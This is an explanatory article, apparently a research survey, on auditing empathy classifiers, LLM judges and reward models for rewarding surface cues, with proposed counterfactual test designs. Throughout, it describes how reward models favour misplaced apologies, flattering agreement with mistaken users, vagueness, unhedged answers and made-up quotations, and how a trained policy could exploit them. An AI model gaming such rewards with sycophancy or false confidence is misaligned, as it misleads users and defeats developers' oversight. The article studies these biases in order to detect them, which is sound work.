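The same caution applies to their most striking finding, that when they shrank the stores, three phrases were enough for some mechanisms to match or beat EPITOME's model at extracting rationales. For emotional reactions, the three were "I know how you feel.", "I'm sorry." and "I feel you." But on this experiment's measure, marking nothing also beats EPITOME's model on emotional reactions, by 67.0 to 64.8. They also used the test results to pick the phrases, and they warn that the finding may not carry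 over to other data.

The accuracy figures are better evidence. They show that someone can do well on this benchmark without knowing what a reply is answering, so a good score cannot establish that a classifier reads the situation. They don't show whether or how EPITOME's model uses the post. Finding that out requires an experiment on the model itself.

### One stock phrase in 2,000 conversations

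For that experiment, Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 conversations from PersonaChat, a collection of everyday chat, and 1,000 from a set of technical-support dialogues about the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted one of three stock phrases into each reply, which usually made the reply nonsensical, and ran EPITOME's model on the altered conversations. The table shows how many conversations out of 1,000 the model labelled as containing the mechanism.

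| Mechanism | Inserted phrase | PersonaChat | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "I know how you feel.", "I'm sorry." or "I feel you." | 997 | 992 |
| Explorations | "Why?", "What happened?" or "Why do you feel like that?" | 969 | 994 |
| Interpretations | "I feel the same way.", "I know how you feel." or "I understand how you feel." | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations | always "I feel the same way." | 990 | 989 |

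The result for interpretations was weaker and differed between the two sets. If each of the three phrases went into about a third of the conversations, "I feel the same way" produced roughly 330 of the positive labels in each set. The other two phrases then triggered the label in about 55% of the PersonaChat conversations that received them, but in only 17% of the Ubuntu ones. The phrases were the same, so something else in the conversation must have affected the label. The experiment can't show whether it was the message or the rest of the reply, because both changed together.

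The experiment's main gap is that Lee and colleagues give no rate for the unedited conversations. People who provide technical support ask a lot of questions, so the model may have labelled many Ubuntu replies as explorations even without the inserted "What happened?". A high starting rate is less likely for emotional reactions, but only a count could confirm that.

It is also unclear whether the labels were wrong. Under EPITOME, a reply contains an emotional reaction if it expresses warmth, compassion or concern, and "I'm sorry" arguably does so even in the middle of advice about a printer driver. If so, the model applied the definition correctly, and a developer would be mistaken to treat the label as a judgment of the whole reply. Either way, a policy trained on the label could be rewarded for a misplaced apology.

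### Later classifiers

Lee and colleagues say they tested one model on one benchmark because few datasets rated the empathy of individual replies in a dialogue. The model was also built on a language model from 2019. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with a newer classifier, although more data is now available. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023), a review since extended to May 2025, covers 82 studies and 45 datasets. Some of these datasets wouldn't suit a replication because they consist of essays or emails by one person, with no exchange in which a reply could misjudge the situation.

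A different experiment, reported in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), comes closest to a counterexample. It tested probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a language model's internal state. The researchers deleted 41 empathy-related keywords from the test texts, an average of 13.5 deletions per pair, and the probe still separated empathic from non-empathic texts perfectly. They conclude that it detects meaning rather than vocabulary. The probe evidently did not need those words, but it might have relied on other features of style, and adding a word like "sorry" might still fool it.

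In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained new empathy evaluators on several kinds of text, partly because earlier evaluators, including EPITOME's, had mostly learned from a single dataset. They checked the new evaluators against human preferences in a user study. Broader training should help with unfamiliar kinds of text, but agreement with people on ordinary replies would not show how an evaluator handles a misplaced apology.

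### Do LLM judges do better?

An LLM judge can process the whole conversation and has far more world knowledge than RoBERTa. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with experts and crowdworkers on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, including EPITOME. In each conversation, one person shares a problem and another offers support. Each dataset had its own framework of rating questions, with 21 questions in total. The experts were three of the paper's authors, two of them senior professors of communication. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

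The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.60, and crowdworkers did so at 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the values in its table have a median of 0.33.) By this measure, the LLM judge was about as reliable as an expert and much more reliable than the crowdworkers who usually produce the labels. The EPITOME labels look generous compared with the experts' ratings, since crowdworkers had found strong interpretations in half of the sampled conversations and the experts found them in a fifth.

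The median hides large differences between questions.

| Question about the reply | Experts with one another | Crowdworkers with experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
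| Is it relevant to the conversation? | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Gemini did best on questions with visible cues, such as whether the supporter asks anything. It did worst on relevance and dismissal, which depend heavily on what the other person said. The result for relevance may be partly noise, since its kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 in further runs with three LLMs and two styles of prompt. Kappa for dismissal never rose above 0.14 in those runs. Kappa can be low because nearly every conversation gets the same rating, so these figures don't prove that the judges overlooked the situation, but an auditor still shouldn't rely on such a judge to catch dismissive replies. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) nevertheless treats all six questions from the same framework, including dismissal,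 as ones LLMs can answer reliably, although the researchers also had people compare some of the conversations.

A judge that rewards surface markers could also have produced the high agreement in this study. Every conversation involved someone in difficulty and someone trying to help, so the study would rarely have exposed a judge that gave credit for any expression of sympathy. The prompt may even have encouraged this, since it included replies such as "That sounds really tough" as models of good practice, along with advice that supporters repeat the speaker's key words.

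*SPLIT* (2026) compares replies in English and Ukrainian and reports that a jury of LLMs scored empathic accuracy too leniently. The jury's scores hardly differed between the two languages, and the researchers suggest that it, too, may respond to surface wording. General leniency could produce the same pattern.

### Ratings that reward a template

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking classifiers and LLM judges, but they also miss things. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 chatbots designed to be empathetic. Developers had typically asked crowdworkers to give single replies one score each for empathy, fluency and relevance, or to choose between two systems' replies.

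The researchers describe a trivial program that would do well under this procedure. It detects whether a message is positive or negative and answers either "I'm happy to hear that." or "I'm sorry to hear that." Each reply looks kind, fluent and relevant on its own, and a rater who reads only one can't tell that the program has just two replies.

Repetition was common but not universal in real systems. The researchers ran nine systems on 5,255 prompts from a standard dataset, for which people had written 5,201 different replies. Four systems produced between 795 and 1,009 different replies, while two produced more than 4,700. All nine used less specific words than people did. The study relied on automatic measures that the researchers had not validated against human judgement, and the systems were small by current standards.

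Newer models write far more fluently, but people may still be rewarding a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters judged replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They found replies from three LLMs more empathic than those of people with a background in psychology, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The study also found the LLMs' replies formulaic. The raters were not necessarily wrong, since a formula can be good advice on how to comfort someone. But training a scorer on their ratings would do little to make it distinguish replies that follow the formula from replies that show an understanding of the particular post.

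### How to repeat the test

An auditor can combine these experiments and fill their gaps. The procedure needs a few hundred conversations, including many in which nobody is upset.

1. **Score the unedited replies.** This supplies the starting rate that Lee and colleagues did not report. If a classifier finds emotional reactions in 4% of Ubuntu replies before the insertion and 99% after it, the phrase is responsible for nearly all of them.
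2. **Insert a stock phrase, and separately a neutral sentence of the same length.** The neutral sentence matters because raters tend to find longer replies more empathetic whatever they contain, a problem that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. Only the extra effect of the stock phrase counts against the scorer.
3. **Keep the reply fixed and swap the message it answers.** Lee and colleagues recommend adding cases of this kind to benchmarks, such as a reply of "That's terrible, I'm sorry" to someone who has been promoted. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) already does something similar for speech, pairing one recorded utterance with several contexts.
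4. **Train a second scorer on the replies alone.** If it predicts the labels almost as well as the full scorer does, the test data cannot show whether the scorer uses the message. A team working on a companion chatbot has made the same comparison, with and without context, for its own judges.

The two-sentence program would pass the third step if the auditor only swapped good news for bad. The auditor also needs messages that share a mood but call for different replies, such as one from a user grieving for a parent and one from a user upset about a parking fine who wants to know how to appeal.

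The amount of empathy people want also varies with the task. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations with AI assistants in which users had stated beforehand how much empathy they wanted. Users wanted much more for distressing or personal situations than for learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. A swapped-context test can therefore include messages where the right amount of empathy is close to none.

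Reward models need one adjustment, since their scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. The auditor needs two messages and two replies. Let b be a message about a bereavement and p one about a promotion, and calculate

D = [r(b, condolence) − r(b, congratulation)] − [r(p, condolence) − r(p, congratulation)].

If the message doesn't affect a reward model's scores, D is 0. A positive D shows that the message affects the scores, but the model can still score the wrong reply higher. Suppose the condolence scores 3 points higher than the congratulation after the bereavement and 1 point higher after the promotion. D is then 2, but the model still gives the condolence a 73% chance of being the preferred reply to the promotion. The auditor should therefore report both differences along with D. These replies differ in many ways, so tracing the error to a particular marker requires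 pairs of replies that differ only in that marker.

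## Measuring a reward model's response to one added marker

An auditor can quickly estimate how much a reward model rewards an apology by scoring a few thousand replies and comparing the average for those that apologise with the average for the rest, but this estimate can be wrong.

### Why correlation is not enough

A reward model's scores can rise with length across ordinary responses but fall when a fixed answer is made longer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the top of public rankings. On a general benchmark, longer responses tended to score higher with all five models, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. But when the researchers had a language model pad out correct solutions to school maths problems, the four recent models became less likely to score a correct solution above a wrong one.

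Long responses in the benchmark may score well because they are more thorough. Some prompts may also attract both long responses and high scores, which would produce a correlation even if length had no effect on the score. Fein and colleagues used a different set of prompts and compared only responses to the same prompt. The correlation between length and score then averaged about 0.10 in absolute value.

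Warm wording invites the same mistake. Apologies cluster in conversations about bad news, and language models that write warmly may also write well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of a feature as

effect = average of [r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)],

where the two versions of response y are the same in every other respect. Ordinary data contains only one version of each response, so the researcher has to create the other. The result is a counterfactual pair.

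Adding a feature to replies and removing it from them can give different estimates of its effect on reward. If a language model wrote an apology unprompted, the situation probably called for one, so an auditor who deletes existing apologies mostly measures how much the reward model values appropriate ones. Inserting apologies into replies that lacked them tests many more misplaced ones. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires both that adding the feature raise the lower-scoring reply's score and that removing it lower the higher-scoring reply's score.

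### Making the pairs

A program can make the cleanest edits, such as deleting every exclamation mark or inserting "I'm so sorry", because it leaves the other words alone. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to formatting in *SteerRM*. A language model wrote each answer with formatting, then made a plain copy by removing only the formatting symbols. A program checked that no symbols remained, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to confirm that the content had not changed.

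Some features, such as a warm tone or agreement with the user, are spread through the whole wording, so mechanical edits don't work for them. Researchers instead ask a language model to rewrite the response and change only the feature being tested, but the model usually changes other things too.

Reber and colleagues tested, among other features, whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score. One review started with a vowel, was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling without being asked. The new version scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original would make starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites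 gives an effect of zero, because both have correct spelling.

When Reber and colleagues added typing errors to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite fell further below zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero. On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported preference for length may come from how people measured it. The simple comparison underestimates the effect of positive sentiment, so it could miss part of a real preference.

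The second rewrite also helps cancel the effect of the rewriter's own style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Without a second rewrite, the auditor would be comparing GPT-4o's style with the original writer's.

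Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Warmth can easily break the first assumption, because a language model told to add warmth tends to add words and one told to remove it tends to cut them. A difference in length therefore remains after the double rewrite.

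### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, summarise a set of counterfactual pairs with two numbers. Let mᵢ be 1 if the scorer prefers the version with the added feature in pair i, and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of human judges. With N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the response with the added feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A skew of 80% is not a flaw if people also prefer the response with the feature 80% of the time, so skew needs to be compared with the human preference rate.

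Matching rates do not guarantee agreement. If people prefer the response with the added apology in 50 of 100 pairs and the scorer scores it higher only in the other 50, both rates are 50% and miscalibration is 100%. If a scorer with skew s made choices unrelated to people's, its expected miscalibration would be s(1 − h) + h(1 − s), where h is the human rate. That is 50% when both rates are 50%, but only 18% when both are 90%. Miscalibration can therefore be low simply because both rates are near 100% or both are near 0%.

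Neither number measures the size of the preference. A reward model that adds 0.01 to the score for every apology has a skew of 100%, and so does one that adds 3. An auditor should also report the average gain in score, because the size of the gain determines how strongly training pushes a policy toward using the marker.

### Results for five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. GPT-4o wrote the responses and did the double rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. They also tested three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

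The table shows how often people and the reward models preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Added feature | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below people |
| Vagueness | well below the models | about 61% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 13% for structure. If the models and people had each favored a feature as often as they did, but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs for jargon and 19% for structure. The models therefore did no better than chance at picking the pairs where people wanted jargon, and much of the agreement on structure arose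 because people and models both usually favored lists.

The researchers also tested whether the difference in each feature between the two responses correlated with which one was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so on average the reward model moderately favored responses with more of a feature, while people slightly favored those with less.

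Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time; for structure, the figure was 65.5%. They conclude that reward models can magnify small imbalances like these. The jargon figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the models learned the annotators' preferences without magnifying them. The models' 47.5% is much closer to the annotators' 54.4% than to the new judges' 20.9%. The new judges saw jargon that GPT-4o had added deliberately, which probably made it more noticeable. Some of the miscalibration may therefore reflect a difference between two groups of people doing different tasks.

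### "You're absolutely right to ask"

The sycophancy pairs come closest to testing warm wording. In the paper's example, the plain answer to a question about exercise lists its benefits, while the edited one begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the question. For the test itself, GPT-4o wrote 100 queries that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" It then made the replies more agreeable by validating the user's view and echoing the user's words, under instructions not to overdo it.

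People and the reward models both preferred the agreeable version about half the time, while the LLM judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time. With at most 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the judges' result.

On the whole, these reward models did not favor affirmation more than people did. They still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, but the human verdicts were close to random. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three judges choosing at random between two replies would average 75%, and the actual judges averaged 74.1%. A human preference rate of 50% could therefore mean that the affirmations improved half of the replies, or that people hardly cared about them, in which case even an excellent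 scorer would appear badly miscalibrated.

Some of the 25 to 35 point gap between people and LLM judges may be due to length rather than affirmation. The instruction for making vague replies more specific asked for roughly equal length, but the instructions for adding and removing agreeable language did not mention length, so the agreeable replies were probably longer. In the separate length test, people disliked added length, and the LLM judges were more favourable to it. The extra words could therefore have made people less likely to prefer a reply whose tone they liked, and the judges more likely to prefer it.

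That gap still matters to a developer who uses an LLM judge as the reward, because the policy will get a higher reward for the longer, more flattering reply regardless of why the judge prefers it.

### Length and agreement in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the second generation of the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model, which is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The table shows the models' results on three tests.

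| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one: concise | Correct solution beats wrong one: padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Sides with user who is wrong | Sides with user who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
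| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

In the length test, the concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the padded correct ones 477. DeBERTa did not reliably score correct solutions above wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but it usually did when padding made the correct solution far longer. The newer models made the opposite error and favored shorter solutions. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

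The older Skywork reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study still preferred longer replies to everyday questions 60% of the time. The two studies used different models and different types of question, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered more. An auditor has to measure the effect of length on the reward model they are auditing, using the kind of conversation it will score.

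To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's question, with wording such as "I think the answer is", and checked whether the reward model favoured a reply that matched it. They kept only questions the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion. DeBERTa favoured the matching reply at nearly the same rate whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Skywork-Qwen-8B usually favoured the matching reply when the suggestion was right, but it also did so on nearly a quarter of the questions when the suggestion was wrong.

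The replies in this test contained only an answer, with no praise or validation. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the tone of a reply, while Fein and colleagues changed whether its answer agreed with the user. An audit needs both tests, because a reward model could pass a test for bias towards kind phrases and still favour agreement with a mistaken user.

### Hedging and vagueness

Reward models can penalise hedging and still reward vagueness, so an audit has to test the two separately.

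An early reward model already penalized hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave the same OpenAssistant DeBERTa model questions about capital cities with replies worded in 30 ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and replies expressing uncertainty ("I think it's") −1.86. The gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain replies corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain ones.

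The confident phrases help explain that gap. They lowered the score by 3.21 points even though they express no doubt, so the model apparently penalized any preamble. The remaining 2.68 points are the difference between uncertain and confident preambles, and are a better estimate of the penalty for hedging itself.

Human annotators had a much milder preference than the reward model against expressions of uncertainty, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones in the datasets behind that model. Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied on plain statements about as often as confident ones, nearly 90% of the time, without planning to check them. A chatbot that learns to drop its hedges would therefore leave many users unaware that an answer was doubtful.

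Later reward models still seem to have this problem. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions. Correct answers beat wrong, direct ones less often when they were hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least of the five models, partly because it was already low. Length alone is unlikely to explain the penalty. The hedge adds seven words, and some of these models score longer answers lower, but padding of about 300 words lowered the four newer models' accuracy by only 7 to 25 points in the maths test.

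The reward models usually preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong and hedging would have been reasonable. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of questions.

Vagueness had the opposite effect in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, where the reward models preferred the vague reply about 61% of the time. Each pair contained a vague reply that touched on many topics without detail and a reply of about the same length that developed a single point. Most of the queries came from researchers asking about work on language technology. Three of the paper's authors judged these pairs, and they agreed with one another more than the human judges did on any other feature.

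Formatting may have contributed to that preference. In the paper's printed example, the vague reply is a series of labelled points, and the same reward models strongly favoured structure. The vague reply contains no expression of doubt, so counting hedges would not reveal its vagueness. A policy rewarded for both vagueness and the absence of hedges could learn to sound certain while making few specific claims.

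### Reward models that dislike exclamation marks and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several cheerful markers. They collected responses that contained a marker, removed it mechanically and had each scorer choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per marker. The table shows how often the version with the marker won, counting a tie as half a win.

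| Scorer | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 70.5% | 64.3% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 26.5% | 72.0% | 21.0% |

For all three markers, GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM judge, and Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to compare responses, tended to choose the version with the marker. ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias, reward models that give each response a score, tended to score the version with exclamation marks lower. FsfairX chose the version with an emoji only 15% of the time.

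These results show that not all reward models reward exclamation marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), citing Zhang and colleagues, lists exclamation marks among the features reward models can reward. Some scorers in the table do reward them, but a correction that subtracted points for exclamation marks would make ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias worse.

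A reward model can also penalise a marker of warmth that people tend to favour. The three reward models that penalised exclamation marks did this, since human annotators in the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined tended to favour them. The annotators also tended to favour affirmative openings, but not emojis.

The pairs came from removing markers that a language model had written, so they mostly test exclamation marks and emojis where they seemed natural. "Sure" also signals willingness to do a task, which is different from telling users that their feelings are justified, so a low score for it is weak evidence of how the same reward model would score an emotional affirmation.

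### Matching the length of warm phrases

Adding a warm phrase also makes a response longer, so the measured change in reward combines the effects of warmth and length. Depending on the reward model, the extra length can exaggerate a preference for warmth or hide it.

As with empathy classifiers, researchers can control for length by comparing a warm phrase, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", with a neutral one of equal length, such as "Here is my reply to you".

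Two invented reward models show the difference this makes.

| Reward model | Plain | Neutral phrase | Warm phrase | Gain over plain | Gain over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes length | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dislikes length | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the neutral phrase, an auditor would report a preference for warmth in the wrong model. The neutral phrase is an imperfect control, since a reward model may penalise it for being pointless. Testing several neutral phrases shows whether the result depends on which one is used.

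### A four-cell test

The earlier comparison of two messages and two replies also works for a single marker. The auditor adds the marker where it fits and where it doesn't. The following scores are hypothetical.

One user writes that their father has died, and another that they just got a promotion. "Would you like to tell me more?" is a reasonable reply to both. For each message, the auditor uses the reward model to score this reply twice, once with a neutral phrase in front and once with an apology of the same length.

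| User's message | With neutral phrase | With apology | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Promotion | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The context effect, the counterpart of D in the earlier comparison, is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the apology raises the score slightly more after a bereavement than after a promotion. But it still raises the score after a promotion, where it is misplaced. The reward model gives the reply with the apology a probability of σ(0.7), about 0.67, of being preferred to the reply without it after the promotion, compared with σ(0.9), about 0.71, after the bereavement.

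Suppose 95% of people would reject the apology after a promotion. The gain in that row should then be about −2.9, since σ(−2.9) is about 0.05. A context effect of 0.2 is far too small to produce that reversal. An auditor who tested only bereavements would see a sensible gain of 0.9 and find nothing wrong.

If the auditor had skipped the neutral phrase and the extra words had added 0.3 to the score with either message, the gains would have been 1.2 and 1.0. The context effect would still have been 0.2, because a constant length effect cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. But the probability for the misplaced apology would have risen to about 0.73, so length matching matters most for the gain used to detect the error.

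Fein and colleagues' hedging test has a similar layout, with a right or wrong answer in place of the two messages. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version above the hedged one almost equally often whether or not the hedge was warranted, about 98% of the time when the answer was wrong and about 99% when it was right.

A real audit needs many messages of each kind. If the gain from an apology varies between messages with a standard deviation of 1, an audit with 100 bereavement messages and 100 promotion messages would measure a context effect of 0.2 to within about 0.28, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 0.14. The misplaced gain of 0.7 is easier to establish, because 100 promotion messages are enough to measure it to within about 0.2.

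## Finding markers that no one thought to test

Paired tests can find only the cues an auditor thinks to test. Apologies and exclamation marks are obvious candidates, but few auditors would think of putting three spaces between words, which can raise the score a response gets from at least one leading reward model. Researchers have developed several ways to look for cues without starting from a list. The choice often depends on access, because an outside auditor may be able to get scores from a reward model without seeing its weights or training data.

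| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Scores, plus language models to propose, rewrite and judge | Cues the judge also likes, and cues missing from the sampled replies |
| Scoring every token | Scores only | Anything longer than a word or part of a word |
| Sparse autoencoder | The model's weights and usually some retraining | Cues that match no clear feature |
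| Training with and without given pairs | The training data and many training runs | Cues that no one labelled in the data |

### Letting a language model propose the cues

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the cycle of guessing what biases a reward model has and testing those guesses. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. Fein and colleagues tested the same model under the name Skywork-Llama-8B. The search has five steps.

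1. **Write prompts.** The researchers listed 20 topics, from Python debugging to emotional support for relationship problems, and had language models write user prompts for each.
2. **Collect replies.** Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. **Propose features.** Another language model read several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and named features that went with high scores. The researchers didn't mention reward models, so that it would not simply list the biases already described in the literature. They also reversed the scores it saw, which encouraged it to look for faults.
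4. **Test each feature.** A rewriter added the feature to existing answers. The reward model scored both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between them.
5. **Select and vary.** The program kept the features that raised the reward most and pleased the judge least, asked for variations on them and tested again.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The main runs tested about 320 features per topic over five rounds. For the final tests, the researchers used rewriters from three companies and required the effect to hold for at least two of them, since any one rewriter might have accidentally changed something besides the feature.

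The triple spaces show why repeated variation helps. One sampled answer to a question about politics contained a typing error, and the search began with the feature "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Both that feature and its first variation, repeated words, lowered the reward. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91, and the search then settled on triple spaces. On new prompts about politics, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, although the judge preferred them only 2% of the time.

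The effect also depended heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. Formatting preferences also varied by topic, though less so. Of seven formatting features, including emojis, the reward model favoured only bold text across a broad mix of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides. An auditor who averages over all topics could therefore miss a large preference that appears in only a few.

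The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, all from seven of those topics. Ten candidates passed both tests on new prompts, including made-up quotations from officials, claims that the assistant learns from its conversations, and technical asides in brackets.

A candidate marker may describe only part of a broader bias. After seeing the made-up quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, which covered specific but false details about an event that never happened. This feature raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred responses with it only 16% of the time. A friendly phrase could also be one example of a broader bias, so an auditor who finds one should also test other phrases that serve the same purpose.

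### The warm phrases it found

Four of the 17 candidates involve warmth, validation or concern. The table gives the range across the three rewriters.

| Added feature | Users' topic | Gain in reward | Judge prefers it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50% | Reward-model test only |
| Affirms that the user's vigilance is responsible scepticism | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9% to 36% | Both |
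| Suggests a mental-health professional if the topic is distressing | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% | Both |
| Encourages the user to document observations or gather evidence | Belief in a conspiracy theory | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11% to 55% | Both |

"Hope this helps!" is the purest surface marker of the four, since it could follow any answer. It failed the judge's test because the judge was indifferent, with a rate of exactly 50% for all three rewriters, so it is not a bias by the paper's definition. But its gain of about 0.92 still matters in training. Suppose a starting model ends one reply in 1,000 this way and the gain is the same for every reply. Under the penalised objective, the share rises to only 0.25% with β = 1. With β = 0.1 it rises to about 91%, though the phrase would harm few users.

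Affirming a conspiracy believer's vigilance is closer to sycophancy. Users in this topic ask for agreement, with prompts such as "So the moon rocks are just props". Praising their scepticism validates how they see themselves without quite endorsing the theory. The effect passed both tests, but it was small for two of the three rewriters. A gain of 0.24 gives the affirming version only a 56% chance of being preferred.

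The suggestion of professional support had by far the largest gain of the four, corresponding to a preference of 92% to 96%. The printed examples show no sign that the user is upset, so this looks like a strong case of concern rewarded in the wrong situation. However, several of the original replies were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that.", and the rewriter added a sentence more than twice as long. The reward model may have scored these replies higher for any addition, whatever it said. The rewriters were told to keep the length roughly the same, but adding a suggestion to so short a reply always lengthens it. Comparing the suggestion with a neutral sentence of the same length would separate the two explanations, and "Hope this helps!" needs the same control.

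### When the judge shares the bias

None of the candidates came from users asking for emotional support, the topic where warmth matters most. Skywork-V2-8B may have no serious fault there, or the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may share its fault. The search keeps only features that the judge rates poorly, so it would discard a stock apology if both the reward model and the judge rated it highly.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly aligned with human values, and they print examples so that readers can check its judgments. This expectation is convincing for triple spaces but less so for warm wording, because the LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, one of them an earlier Claude model, favoured agreeable replies much more than people did.

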